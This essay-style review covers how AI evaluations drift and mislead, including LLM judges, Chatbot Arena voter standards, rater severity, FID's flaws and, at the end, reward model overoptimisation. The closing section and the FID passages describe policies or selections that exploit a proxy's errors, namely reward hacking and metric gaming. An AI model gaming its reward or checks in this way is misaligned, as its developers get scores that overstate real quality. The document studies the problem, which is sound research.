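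Even good comparison models leave many comparisons uninformative. The share that separated two models ranged from 45% with o3 to 61% with o3 Mini. If one model wins 55% of the informative comparisons, it takes about 617 of them to tell the two models apart. That requires between 1,012 and 1,372 prompts, more than the benchmark has. Changing the comparison model affected agreement with Chatbot Arena's human ranking about as much as changing the judge did. Don-Yehiya and colleagues suggest trying candidate comparison models on a small sample before the full run, since 10 prompts were enough to identify the worst ones. They also warn that stronger comparison models will be needed as the models being evaluated improve.

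### Changes that anchors miss

The identification argument runs in one direction. If the anchors' scores move, the judge has changed, but a judge can change without moving them.

Li's monitor tracks the average gap, so it could miss a change in how a judge ranks the answers. It could also miss a judge that has become stricter on some answers and more lenient on others, as Gemma did in Zhang and Yang's tests.

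Pooling anchors across topics dilutes a change confined to one topic. If a judge becomes 0.15 stricter only on coding answers, and these make up a sixth of the anchors, the average falls by 0.025. The number of anchors needed grows roughly with the inverse square of the shift, so detection takes about 36 times as many as it would if the judge had become 0.15 stricter on everything. Separate bets for six topics would need only about 8 times as many, even with a sixfold higher threshold. Li pooled the anchors anyway, assuming that most judge changes are general, but had to divide the main monitor by topic because the pooled version never detected a mild fault in one topic at any of the three sampling rates tried.

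The anchors may lack some kinds of answer altogether. Suppose the chatbot starts to edit spreadsheets and a new judge is stricter only about spreadsheets. Only the main alarm can sound, and the verdict will be "system" no matter how many anchors the company has. Someone should therefore read a sample of the new answers before acting on that verdict.

If anchor items leak into a judge's training data, they can fail to reveal that the judge has changed. Both of Li's datasets are public, including the human ratings, so a later judge trained on them could reproduce those ratings on the anchors while scoring new answers quite differently. If the original judge matched the human ratings on average, the average gap between judge and human scores on the anchors would stay the same. Private anchors are safer, but each rescoring sends them to the judge's provider, whose terms determine whether they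 can be used for training. *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* recommends testing on papers whose acceptance decisions came after the model's training. Frozen anchors lose that protection as new versions train on later data, and their human labels may also go out of date.

### Adding new items to an old scale

A team can deal with several of these problems by adding new anchors from current traffic, but then it needs to know how scores on the new set relate to scores on the old one. Exam boards have a similar problem when candidates sit a different paper each year. They can repeat some of last year's questions or have the same people answer both sets. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) uses the second method, with language models that answer every question. The equivalent for a judge is to have one version of the judge score the old and new anchors on the same day, so that any difference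 between the averages comes from the items.

Habba, Itzhak and colleagues (2026), in *Growing Pains*, use repeated questions to keep models' scores comparable while a benchmark grows. They rely on item response theory, which educational testers developed to separate a person's ability from a question's difficulty. In its simplest form, the probability of a correct answer is

$$P = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(a\theta+d)}}$$

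where $\theta$ is the model's ability, $d$ the easiness of the question, and $a$ how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. (Habba and colleagues give each model several abilities.) The scale has no natural zero. Adding 1 to every ability and subtracting $a$ from every $d$ leaves all the predictions the same. If researchers re-estimate everything whenever they add questions, a model's ability can therefore change although it has answered nothing new.

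Fixed-parameter calibration prevents this by keeping $a$ and $d$ constant for the old anchor questions and estimating them only for the new questions. Suppose $a$ is 1 for every question. A model that answers 73% of anchors with $d = 0$ correctly has an ability of 1. If models of that ability get a new question right half the time, its $d$ must be −1. A later model with an ability of 2 should answer the new question correctly 73% of the time, even if no one reruns the earlier models.

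Habba and colleagues tested the method on about 400 models. With 100 anchor questions per dataset, it predicted a model's full score to within 2 to 3 percentage points, and the error stayed low as they added datasets. On six general benchmarks, its rankings had a Spearman correlation of 0.94 with the full results, compared with 0.91 for a random sample of the same size. On 57 MMLU subjects, random samples of 50 or more questions did equally well. Choosing the questions with the highest $a$ gave much larger errors than choosing a varied set, because the high-$a$ questions covered only part of the range.

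*Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) notes that a fixed set of anchors measures a model poorly if few of them are near the limit of its ability, so it generates new items there and places them on the existing scale. Habba and colleagues also needed many reference models. Their results on the six benchmarks were unstable with 25 and reliable only with about 100, far more than the number of versions most judges will ever have.

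Leakage also affects the link between old and new questions. If later models have trained on the anchors, they will seem more capable than they are, and any new question calibrated on their answers will seem harder than it is.

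## When human standards move: votes on unchanged models

A team that relies on a frozen anchor's stored human score assumes that people would still give the same score today. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) tested that assumption on Chatbot Arena votes in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*. Between May 2023 and August 2024, voters became steadily more likely to reject answers from language models that had not changed.

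### 1.26 million votes on fixed models

Arena's visitors write their own prompts and choose among four votes: one for each answer, one for a tie and one for "both are bad". The models' names appear only after the vote, so their reputations can't influence it. "Both are bad" is the site's closest equivalent to a pass-or-fail label because it compares the answers with whatever the voter considers acceptable. It requires both answers to fail, so the failure rate for single answers would be higher than the share of "both are bad" votes.

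The site's public log includes 129 models for this period. Chen and colleagues kept 33 dated snapshots that vendors publish as fixed versions and 73 open-weight models with a single set of weights. They dropped the other 23 names, such as "gemini-pro", because the model behind each name could change. That left 1,260,967 votes on 2,231 pairs.

They then compared each pair of models only with itself over time, because the mix of models on the site kept changing. Within the same pair, the share of "both are bad" votes, which averaged 17.1%, rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. Voters cast 92% of these votes in 2024, and a typical pair was in use for only about two months, so the estimate combines many short, overlapping histories. A simpler check used fourteen pairs with at least 50 votes in both years. The share rose in all fourteen, from 15.5% to 23.3% on average.

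The site-wide share hardly moved, from 19.4% in the first month to 20.6% in the last, so it did not show how much the models had improved. A typical model from August 2024 would be expected to score about 78% against a typical one from May 2023.

Choices between two answers were more stable. Suppose a voter would score two answers 5 and 6 out of 10 and rejects anything below 5.5. The second answer wins. If the voter's bar rises to 6.5, the vote becomes "both are bad", although the voter still thinks the second answer is better. The 2024 data fit this pattern. The share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.91 points a month, while the stronger model's share of votes that picked a winner showed no trend. The 2023 data fit less well, because the stronger model's share fell by as much as 9.4 points and only partly recovered, though on far fewer votes.

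### Correcting one model's votes with the others'

Eighteen of the fixed models had at least 10,000 votes spread over at least four months. For 17 of them, the share of "both are bad" votes rose significantly in comparisons that included the model, and the average trend was 1.40 points a month. A company that watched only its own model's votes would probably have concluded that the model was getting worse.

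Chen and colleagues corrected each model's votes using pairs that didn't include it. In this invented example, the first row follows model M against the same opponents for three months:

| | March | April | May |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Both are bad" on M's pairs | 15.0% | 16.6% | 18.0% |
| Change since March on pairs without M | 0 | +1.5 | +2.8 |
| M's pairs after subtracting that change | 15.0% | 15.1% | 15.2% |

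M's share rises by 1.5 points a month without the correction and by 0.1 points with it. If M's operator had damaged the model in May and the share had jumped to 26%, the corrected share would have been 23.2%, and the problem would still have been visible.

On the real data, the correction reduced the average trend from 1.40 to 0.19 points a month. Three models still rose significantly, and one fell significantly. Each model's correction is estimated without its own votes, so the result isn't circular.

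The correction removes any effect that all pairs share in a given month. If everyone had started to write harder prompts, or a redesigned page had encouraged people to press the fourth button, the correction would have removed that effect too. It is therefore useful whatever the cause, but its success doesn't show that people's standards had risen.

### Different voters, harder prompts or altered models

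To test whether the 2024 voters were harsher people than those of 2023, Chen and colleagues followed voters through a scrambled identifier based on their network address. Among the 24,508 identifiers seen over at least a month, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.90 percentage points a month. The rise was 2.30 points a month when the same identifier voted on the same pair more than a month apart, though this figure comes from only 11,642 votes. First-time voters also became harsher, by 1.25 points for each month later that they arrived. Several people can share an address, but a change in who was voting is unlikely to explain all of the increase.

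Harder prompts are more difficult to rule out as an explanation, because the log contains no text. It has only each prompt's language and length, flags for code and mathematics, and seven difficulty tags that a language model assigned afterwards. Controlling for these, and for whether the conversation continued, lowered the trend only to 1.57 points. On easy English prompts with a single exchange, the trend was 1.30 points.

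But these controls explain only about 2% of the variation in votes on a given pair, so prompts could have become harder in ways that the tags miss. Following the same voter doesn't rule this out, because the voter writes new prompts each time and may learn which questions are hard for models. The trend was similar among prompts that recurred often, at 1.61 points, but with a standard error of 0.96 it is compatible with no rise.

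The models may also have changed while keeping the same name, since an operator can change a snapshot's system prompt or its limit on answer length. The researchers checked for this by measuring the length of each model's answers over time, and only 8 of 40 models passed their strict test of stability. The trend was 1.16 points a month on pairs of those eight, and 0.97 on pairs of dated snapshots among them. These subsets cover different models and months, so the lower figures don't prove that altered models caused the rest of the rise, but they are a reason to treat 1.71 as a high estimate of the change in voters.

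Arena's developers changed the code of the voting page 56 times in this period. Comparing votes only within the intervals between changes gives a rise of 1.03 points a month.

Gradually rising standards don't easily explain two sudden jumps in the share. It rose by 5.0 points when GPT-4o arrived in May 2024, and by 8.7 points in the last week of the data, when traffic surged. A launch may attract visitors who test models with trick questions. Without the last week, the trend is 1.56.

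The rise appeared in all 28 of the researchers' robustness checks and was statistically significant in all but the one on recurring prompts. Pickier voters are the most plausible main cause. They may have demanded more, or they may have read more closely and noticed more flaws, but votes can't show which. The data also can't show that better models made people pickier, because the models' average quality rose almost in a straight line with time. Seeing a strong model in one vote didn't make people harsher in the next. Chen and colleagues propose a more direct test, in which people would see stronger or weaker AI and then rate the same saved answers.

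### Strict and lenient raters

Labels also vary within a single day, depending on who gives them. Educational testers have long used statistical models to separate the quality of an essay from the severity of the person marking it. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026), in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, applied one of these, the many-facet Rasch model, to ratings of news summaries, most of them written by AI. For two neighbouring marks, $k-1$ and $k$, the model is

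$$\log\frac{P_k}{P_{k-1}} = \theta - \delta - \rho - \tau_k$$

Here $\theta$ is the quality of the summary, $\delta$ is the difficulty of the criterion and $\rho$ is the rater's severity. The last term, $\tau_k$, describes how readily that rater moves up to mark $k$, so it can show whether the rater keeps to the middle of the scale.

With a pass-or-fail mark and both $\delta$ and $\tau_k$ at zero, a summary of quality 1 passes 88% of the time with a lenient rater (severity −1) and 50% of the time with a strict rater (severity +1). A system whose answers go mostly to lenient raters will therefore appear better than an equally good system whose answers go to strict ones.

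In the summary data, 15 trained raters scored accuracy, coherence, coverage and overall quality from 1 to 7. Three raters were consistently lenient and three were mostly strict, and one of the strict raters also favoured the middle of the scale. Agreement between raters was poor to moderate (weighted kappa 0.31 to 0.50), partly because so many scores were at the top of the scale.

The statistical adjustment changed the ranking of the 19 sources of summaries. By raw averages, a model trained on human-written summaries came second and one trained with human feedback came third. A simpler statistical model without rater terms also swapped these two, so rater severity can't explain that change. Adding the rater terms shifted the order further, but no independent measure was available to show which order was right. The researchers had to fit each source separately because they couldn't estimate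 a joint model, so comparing the results assumes that the separate scales match.

The model can estimate severity only if raters have marked some of the same outputs, or outputs connected through other raters. Even with plenty of overlap, it can't detect that a whole panel has become stricter, because adding 1 to every rater's severity lowers the marks exactly as much as subtracting 1 from every output's quality. Telling the two apart requires the panel to re-mark some outputs it marked before.

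### Answers with two defensible labels

Raters can also disagree because more than one label is reasonable. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens when a judge's developers ignore this. The usual instructions require one label for each answer, so a rater who finds two labels reasonable has to pick one, and the recorded data don't show that the other was acceptable. A "response set", in which the rater marks every reasonable label, keeps that information.

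Forcing a single label can lead a developer to choose the wrong judge. Suppose people and two judges check 100 answers for toxicity. They all agree that 50 are harmless and 20 are toxic. The other 30 are open to either reading:

| Labels for the 30 arguable answers | When one label is required | When all reasonable labels are allowed |
|---|---|---|
| People | Not toxic | Either |
| Judge X | Toxic | Either |
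| Judge Y | Not toxic | Not toxic |

With one label per answer, Judge Y matches people on all 100 answers and Judge X on only 70, so the developer chooses Y. The developer then uses Y to block every answer that could reasonably be called toxic. People's response sets include "toxic" for 50 answers, so those 50 should be blocked. X would have blocked exactly those 50, but Y blocks only 20 of them. X's response sets matched people's, and X differed only in which label it gave when it had to choose one.

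Guerdan and colleagues tested nine commercial models as judges on 11 rating tasks. Judges selected by agreement on single labels performed up to 31% worse in use than judges selected with response sets. An earlier version of the paper, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, gives an example from rating the fluency of summaries. A common measure of agreement favoured GPT-3.5 Turbo, although Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave the least biased estimate of how many summaries were fluent. Choosing GPT-3.5 Turbo added 28 percentage points to the error in that estimate.

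The datasets contained only human raters' single labels, so the researchers had to simulate the raters' response sets. They varied how often a rater who chose the negative label would also have accepted the positive one, over the range they had measured in the judges. Their results show how badly judge selection can go wrong, but not how often it does.

They recommend giving raters a clearly defined "maybe" option where possible, or else collecting response sets. If a team already has single labels, it can collect both single labels and response sets for a small sample and use the relation between them to adjust the rest. In the experiments, adjusting with 100 such items worked almost as well as using complete response sets.

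Arguable answers also make labels unstable over time. If next year's raters call half of the 30 arguable answers toxic, the toxic share rises from 20% to 35%, even if everyone still considers both labels reasonable.

### Criteria that change during grading

A person's standard can even change during one grading session. Shankar and colleagues (2024) found this in *Who Validates the Validators?*, a study of EvalGen, a tool that helps people write automatic checks for a language model's output. EvalGen suggests criteria and drafts several checks, either as code or as prompts for a judge. The user grades a sample of outputs, and the tool keeps the checks that best match those grades.

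Users needed criteria before they could grade, but they also worked out their criteria by grading. Shankar and colleagues call this criteria drift. Some criteria depended on the particular outputs users had seen, which is a problem for any evaluation that assumes people can write a complete rubric in advance.

Suppose someone is grading 50 answers and decides at the twentieth that an answer should fail if it leaves an important warning until the last line. The first 19 labels follow the old rule. If five of those answers passed despite a late warning, a judge that applies the final rubric perfectly will appear to make five errors, and its agreement with the labels will be 90%. Regrading the early answers once the criteria have settled would fix this with little work. But the criteria will have settled only for the kinds of output the person has seen, and a new model may make mistakes that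 the rubric doesn't cover.

### Keeping the old standard or relabelling

In the earlier table of a hundred answers, people called 80 good and the judge passed 72. Suppose a new panel reads the same answers two years later and changes ten of the good ones to bad, leaving 70, and that the judge had passed seven of those ten. The judge's specificity falls from 80% to 63% and its sensitivity rises from 85% to 87%, although its verdicts haven't changed. The Rogan-Gladen correction gives 80% with the old error rates, which is the share of answers that satisfied people then, and 70% with the new ones, which is the share that satisfies people now.

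Freezing the old labels keeps scores comparable but makes them less relevant, because answers that people would now reject still count as good. The scores may also distinguish less well between new systems once all of them pass nearly everything by the old standard.

Freezing the human standard is also hard, because stored labels apply only to stored answers. A new system produces new answers, and even the same raters may not judge them by the standard they used in 2023. A team could use a pinned judge calibrated on the old labels, but the judge's error rates may not hold for the new system. Otherwise, the team has to use today's raters and estimate how far their standard has moved.

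Relabelling keeps the standard current, but the new results can't be compared directly with earlier ones. Suppose people called 80% of an old system's answers good in 2023 and call 78% of a new system's answers good today. The new system looks slightly worse. But if today's raters would call only 70% of the old system's answers good, the new system is 8 points better by today's standard. A team can find this out only if today's raters also label the old system's answers.

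Relabelling a sample of the old answers makes the old and new scores comparable again. If 10% of 200 old answers change from good to bad and none change the other way, the team would know the shift to within about 4 points. It could then add 10 points to the new system's 78% and estimate that 88% of its answers would have satisfied people in 2023.

That estimate assumes that the stricter standard lowers both systems' scores equally, which it won't if one system has many more borderline answers. Arena data somewhat support this assumption, since "both are bad" votes rose at similar rates on the weakest third of pairs (1.63 points a month) and the strongest third (1.75). Even if it holds, the estimated shift can only be used to convert average scores, and doesn't show which individual answers people would now reject.

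Chen and colleagues recommend reporting scores by both a fixed standard and the current one, because a measure of satisfaction should reflect a rise in what users need. This seems right where a team can collect the extra labels. If it can't, the current standard matters more for deciding whether to release a system, and the fixed standard matters more for claiming that systems have improved.

A cheaper way to measure progress is to show people a new system's answers beside stored answers from an old one and ask which are better. People's choices on Arena were stable in 2024, which suggests that this method avoids much of the problem of changing standards. However, people can prefer one answer to another without finding either good enough.

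## A frozen neural network as the reference: Inception and the Fréchet distance

Arena's voters became harsher while the models they judged stayed the same. A neural network with fixed weights avoids this drift. Since 2017, researchers have scored image generators with the same fixed network, Inception-v3, a classifier trained to sort photographs into the 1,000 categories of ImageNet, a large labelled collection. Inception-v3 is about as stable as a reference can be, but researchers have found several ways in which scores based on it mislead.

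### Comparing two collections of images

When a generator produces a picture of a dog, there is no correct picture to compare it with. *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule* (Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues, 2017) therefore compared a collection of generated images with a collection of real ones. The generated images came from generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which one network makes images and another is trained to tell them from real ones. An earlier measure, the Inception Score, was high if Inception-v3 recognised a clear object in each image and a variety of objects overall, but it did not use real images.

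To calculate their replacement, the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), researchers pass the real images through Inception-v3 and record the 2,048 numbers in the layer just before the network chooses a category. These numbers are an image's features. They do the same with 50,000 generated images, then compare the two sets:

$$\mathrm{FID} = \lVert \mu_r-\mu_g \rVert^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\big(\Sigma_r+\Sigma_g-2(\Sigma_r\Sigma_g)^{1/2}\big)$$

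Here $\mu_r$ and $\mu_g$ are the average features of the real and generated images. The covariance matrices $\Sigma_r$ and $\Sigma_g$ record how much each feature varies and which features vary together, and Tr adds up a matrix's diagonal. Lower scores are better. With only one feature, the formula reduces to

$$(\mu_r-\mu_g)^2 + (\sigma_r-\sigma_g)^2$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation. If the feature has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 in the real images, and 0.5 and 0.8 in the generated ones, the distance is 0.25 + 0.04 = 0.29. The first part comes from the shift in the average and the second from the generated images' lack of variety.

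The formula compares only means and covariances. A feature that is −1 half the time and 1 the other half has a distance of 0 from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, although the two distributions have very different shapes. A generator that copied its training images would also get a nearly perfect score.

Heusel and colleagues tested FID by damaging photographs of celebrities in six ways, including blur, noise and swirls. FID rose with every increase in damage, while the Inception Score sometimes stayed flat or improved. On this basis, they described FID as consistent with human judgement. That description is reasonable for heavily blurred faces, but the test doesn't show that FID can rank two good generators with different flaws.

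### Preprocessing is part of the instrument

Inception-v3 takes images of 299 by 299 pixels, so larger images have to be shrunk first. Good software blurs an image slightly before discarding pixels, because fine detail such as hair otherwise turns into jagged false patterns. Parmar, Zhang and Zhu (2021), in *On Aliased Resizing and Surprising Subtleties in GAN Evaluation*, found that the imaging library PIL adjusted the blur to the amount of shrinking, but the common PyTorch and TensorFlow versions of FID didn't.

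They shrank portraits from FFHQ, a collection of face photographs, in five ways and compared each result with the same portraits shrunk by PIL's bicubic method. They then repeated the comparison with faces generated by StyleGAN2, a leading GAN:

| Method of shrinking | FID of the same real portraits | FID of StyleGAN2's faces |
|---|---|---|
| PIL, bicubic | 0 | 2.98 |
| PIL, bilinear | 0.64 | 4.03 |
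| TensorFlow, bilinear | 4.34 | 7.45 |
| PyTorch, bilinear | 4.36 | 7.45 |
| Discarding pixels without blur | 7.43 | 10.67 |

Real portraits should score close to 0, but with PyTorch's method they score 4.36, which is worse than StyleGAN2's fakes with the matching method. Competing generators typically differed by less than 1 point on these portraits, so a mismatch in software could easily reverse a ranking. Such a mismatch can occur when one team publishes the statistics for the real images and another processes its generated images with different software. When both sets went through PyTorch's method, StyleGAN2 scored 2.75, close to the original 2.98.

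File formats also affect FID. Saving the portraits as JPEGs at PIL's default quality hardly changed how they looked, but gave them an FID of about 21 against the originals. Compression can improve a score too. Compressing StyleGAN2's generated churches lowered their FID from 4.00 to 3.48, because the real church photographs were JPEGs and the generator hadn't fully learned to imitate their compression.

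A published FID depends on the resizing software, the file format and the number of images as well as the network's weights, so freezing the weights doesn't fully standardize the measurement. Parmar and colleagues released a standard implementation, clean-fid, with precomputed statistics for common image datasets, which lets teams at least make the same choices.

### Faces judged by their bow ties

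ImageNet has no category for a person or a face. In *The Role of ImageNet Classes in Fréchet Inception Distance*, Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues (2022) added one generated portrait at a time to a set of 49,999 and traced which parts of the picture most influenced FID. These were mostly outside the face, in places where Inception-v3 had detected a bow tie, a seat belt or a graduation cap.

This suggested a way to lower FID without improving the generator. The researchers had StyleGAN2 produce 250,000 faces and calculated how often to pick each one so that the features of the selection matched those of the real portraits. They then drew 50,000 faces with those probabilities and measured the distance with four networks:

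| Network | Random selection | Optimised selection | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 (classifies ImageNet) | 5.30 | 1.78 | −66% |
| ResNet-50 (classifies ImageNet) | 6.11 | 3.85 | −37% |
| SwAV (learned without category labels) | 1.42 | 1.24 | −13% |
| CLIP (learned from captioned images) | 2.76 | 2.64 | −4% |

The researchers saw no clear improvement in the faces, although a fall of two thirds would normally count as a breakthrough. Obvious defects were about as common in the faces that the method favoured as in those it avoided.

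A good generator should reproduce the whole collection, so getting the share of bow ties right may be a real improvement. It was probably a small one, though, because the distance measured with CLIP hardly changed. We would expect the largest fall on Inception-v3, because the researchers optimised the selection for it. The large fall on ResNet-50 is more informative, because they hadn't used that network to choose the faces and it shares little with Inception-v3 apart from having learned ImageNet's categories.

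The same thing can happen by accident. Projected FastGAN trains its generator against a network pretrained on ImageNet, the dataset that FID's Inception network also learned from. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues compared it with StyleGAN2 at similar FIDs and found many more distorted faces among Projected FastGAN's images. Human raters in an earlier study had also preferred StyleGAN2's faces, and the Fréchet distance measured with CLIP was lower for StyleGAN2. FID is not independent of the generator here, just as a classifier is not independent of a model whose training data it filtered.

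### A thousand people and 41 generators

*Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics* (Stein, Cresswell and colleagues, 2023) reports a broader test, with 207,000 responses from more than 1,000 paid participants. Each participant saw one image at a time and decided whether it was real or generated. A generator's human error rate is the share of its images that people misjudged, so higher is better. The study covered 41 generators on four collections: small pictures of objects and animals, ImageNet, bedrooms and FFHQ's faces.

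FID had no strong correlation with the human error rate except on the small pictures. Diffusion models, which make an image by removing noise step by step, were significantly more realistic than every other type on three of the four collections and about level with GANs on faces. But GANs often had better FIDs. The disagreement also appeared on ImageNet, so it can't be due only to using Inception-v3 on kinds of picture it wasn't trained on.

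FID also measures variety, which people can't assess from single images, so Stein and colleagues checked on ImageNet whether greater variety could explain the GANs' scores. GigaGAN's images were less varied within each category than those of most diffusion models, yet its FID was better.

They then repeated the comparison with eight other networks. DINOv2, which was trained on a large collection of unlabeled images, matched human judgments much better than Inception-v3, as did a large version of CLIP. Changing the distance formula while keeping the same network barely changed the rankings, so the main problem was the features. Stein and colleagues recommended replacing Inception-v3 with DINOv2 in all such measures. However, they chose DINOv2 from the nine networks partly because it matched these participants' judgments, so it may match those of new raters on new generators less well.

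### Scores better than those of real photographs

Inception-v3 was a more useful reference when generators were poor. Heusel and colleagues' GANs scored between 9.5 and 57.5 on various datasets, and a drop of several points probably meant visibly better images. ImageNet generators now score so low that the number has little to do with how real an image looks.

*Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation* (Yang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) reports an FID of 1.68 for the 50,000 real photographs in ImageNet's validation set. The score is not 0 because researchers calculate FID against the training photographs, which are a different sample. Several recent generators score better, including BAR-L at 1.01. By this measure, their images are closer to the training photographs than the validation photographs are, although people can still tell the generated images from real ones.

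Yang and colleagues also trained generators to minimise FID directly. This had seemed impractical because each training step would have to process tens of thousands of images. The researchers kept running averages of the features' means and covariances, so each step only had to calculate how to improve the latest 1,024 images. The best result was an FID of 0.72.

They also tested the measure by using the method to train the same small generator against different networks. The CLIP column in the table shows each version's distance from the training photographs, divided by the distance between the real validation photographs and the training photographs. None of these versions had trained against CLIP.

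| Images | FID | Distance by CLIP (real = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Real validation photographs | 1.68 | 1.0 |
| Original generator | 3.31 | 23.3 |
| Trained against Inception-v3 | 0.81 | 21.1 |
| Trained against DINOv2 | 4.89 | 15.8 |
| Trained against MAE | 6.42 | 13.2 |
| Trained against SigLIP2 | 7.71 | 10.8 |

Of the four trained versions, the one with the best FID scored worst by CLIP, and the one with the worst FID scored best. Some of the agreement between SigLIP2 and CLIP may arise because both learned from captioned images, but DINOv2 and MAE did not learn from captioned images. Yang and colleagues thought objects were better structured in the versions trained against the newer networks.

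One deliberately extreme run trained the generator with steps 100 times larger than usual. Its FID was 2.09, better than the original's 3.31, but the images had unnatural colours and obvious defects. *AdvFD* (2026) calls this general problem "Fréchet hacking", where the score improves quickly on the networks used in training and much more slowly on others.

### Replacements, and whether people have checked them

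Yang and colleagues propose a measure called FDr⁶, which averages the results from six networks. For each network, they divide the generated images' distance from the training set by the real validation images' distance:

$$\mathrm{FDr} = \frac{\mathrm{FD}(\text{generated},\,\text{training})}{\mathrm{FD}(\text{validation},\,\text{training})}$$

Real validation photographs score 1 on every network. BAR-L, which beats them on FID, has an FDr⁶ of 3.57. Because FDr⁶ is an average of six ratios, networks with large ratios dominate it. For the original generator in the table above, the six ratios add up to about 82. SigLIP2 and CLIP, which both learned from captions, account for 54 of that, or about two thirds.

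To check their results, Yang and colleagues collected 2,929 votes from 17 people on pairs of image grids. People preferred the retrained generators to the originals in all three model families, but training had improved both FID and FDr⁶ in those cases, so the votes can't show which measure is better. People also preferred real photographs to the strongest generator's images, even though the generator's FID was 0.77 and the photographs' was 1.68, which is evidence against relying on FID at such low values. The votes aren't enough to show that FDr⁶ would rank a dozen generators as people do, and Yang and colleagues say that FDr⁶ shouldn't replace human evaluation.

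Other proposals have been checked in different ways. For *APEX* (2026), annotators gave 900 new ratings, but to deliberately damaged images, as in the original test of FID. For ten actual generators, the paper uses existing ratings. *WaiT for the Signal* (2026) also relies on existing ratings, which cover 116 kinds of distortion, and reports correlations of about 0.70 for two variants of the Fréchet distance. *MIND* (2026) mainly aims to need fewer images (5,000 instead of 50,000). It keeps Inception-v3's features for its results and cites a high correlation with FID as evidence that it works. That correlation supports using MIND as a substitute for FID that needs fewer images, but it can't show that MIND is more accurate.

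Of the replacements described here, DINOv2's features have the strongest support from new human ratings, and those ratings date from 2023. Nobody seems to have repeated a study of that size on 2026 generators.

### What researchers use in 2026

FID remains the usual choice, and *MIND* calls it the de facto standard. The survey *Face De-Identification* (2026) found that nearly all generative methods for disguising faces report it, although Kynkäänniemi and colleagues found that FID responds to accessories in images of faces. *CrowdH-Edit* (2026) uses it for synthetic pictures of crowds at the Hajj.

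Some uses are even further from ImageNet's photographs. *AEGIS* (2026) applies FID to generated images for academic papers. It warns that the Inception Score may not suit such images because of its link to ImageNet, but gives no similar warning for FID, which uses the same kind of network. *Rethinking Floorplan Generation with Space Syntax* (2026) reports that replacing 15% of a set of architectural drawings brought the average size of the plans closer to that of real plans but made FID worse.

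Work on ImageNet itself shows signs of change. *FeaTok* (2026) reports FDr⁶ in the main text and moves conventional FID to an appendix, citing Yang and colleagues' finding about real photographs.

### The case for keeping the old score

Anyone with the images can calculate FID without recruiting raters, so a team can use it on hundreds of versions during development. *When Are Two Scores Better Than One?* (2026) lists many of the criticisms but still defends automated measures as a reproducible baseline when large human studies are impractical.

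Kynkäänniemi and colleagues consider FID highly dependable for following a single training run, and they note that large values reliably indicate failed training. Adjusting a generator's settings to lower FID also usually improves its images. FID is less dependable for comparing different architectures or training methods, because its biases are then less likely to cancel.

FID sometimes gets worse when individual images get better, and this isn't always a flaw in the metric. *What Does Fréchet Distance Measure?* (2026) describes a setting in Stable Diffusion 1.5 that makes each image match its prompt better but makes FID worse. Such settings often reduce variety, which a measure of the whole collection should penalise.

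FIDs from different years are comparable only if the teams prepared their images in the same way, so keeping FID does not by itself make new results comparable with old ones. Researchers can also change the reference network without losing comparisons with earlier models, as long as the old generators or their images remain available. Yang and colleagues generated 50,000 new images from each earlier model's public weights and scored them all with the same software. They reported FID so that readers could compare the results with older papers, but they could also use the same images to calculate FDr⁶ for models that predate it. I think researchers should report FID alongside a newer distance for a few years, and stop treating differences below 1.68 on ImageNet as progress unless people can see them.

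## A learned model in place of human judgement: the gold reward model experiment

A developer who trains a language model against a reward model has to decide when to stop, because with enough training the language model will learn to exploit the reward model's errors. Finding the right point with human raters is expensive because they would have to judge answers from many stages of training, and the differences between stages are often small. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided this cost by using a second, larger reward model in place of human raters. Other researchers have since reused the method.

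### Gold, proxy and policy

The "gold" reward model had 6 billion parameters, and OpenAI had trained it on people's comparisons for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. The proxies were smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. The policy, the language model that wrote the answers, had 1.2 billion parameters in most experiments.

The gold model scored pairs of answers from the policy, and the researchers marked the higher-scoring answer as preferred. They made 100,000 comparisons this way, trained the proxies on up to 90,000 of them and kept the rest for testing. Then they optimised the policy against one proxy at a time. The gold model scored the results but did not influence the optimisation.

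The experiment used two optimisation methods. Best-of-n selection samples n answers to a prompt from the policy and keeps the one the proxy scores highest, leaving the policy's weights unchanged. Reinforcement learning updates the weights so that the policy produces high-scoring answers more often.

### Distance from the starting policy

To compare different amounts of optimisation, Gao and colleagues measured how far the outputs had moved from those of the starting policy. They used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of

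$$\log\frac{\text{probability of the answer now}}{\text{probability of the answer at the start}}$$

over the answers the optimised policy gives. If a policy now always gives an answer that it used to give 1% of the time, the divergence is log 100, or about 4.6. For best-of-n selection, the researchers calculated it directly:

$$\mathrm{KL} = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

With $d$ as the square root of the divergence, these curves fitted the average gold scores:

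$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d\,(\alpha-\beta d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

The starting policy scores 0. The constant $\alpha$ sets how quickly the gold score rises at first, and $\beta$ sets how strongly its curve bends downwards.

The following table uses invented constants, 1 for $\alpha$ and 0.25 for $\beta$, and assumes a proxy score that rises by 1.2 for each unit of $d$:

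| Answers to choose from | $d$ | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 | 1.2 | 0.75 |
| 147 | 2 | 2.4 | 1.00 |
| 22,000 | 3 | 3.6 | 0.75 |
| 24 million | 4 | 4.8 | 0 |

The gold score peaks at $d = 2$, where the proxy chooses from about 147 answers. The gold score is no higher when the proxy chooses from 22,000 answers than when it chooses from 6, although the proxy score is three times as high. Researchers call it overoptimisation when the proxy score keeps rising while the true score falls.

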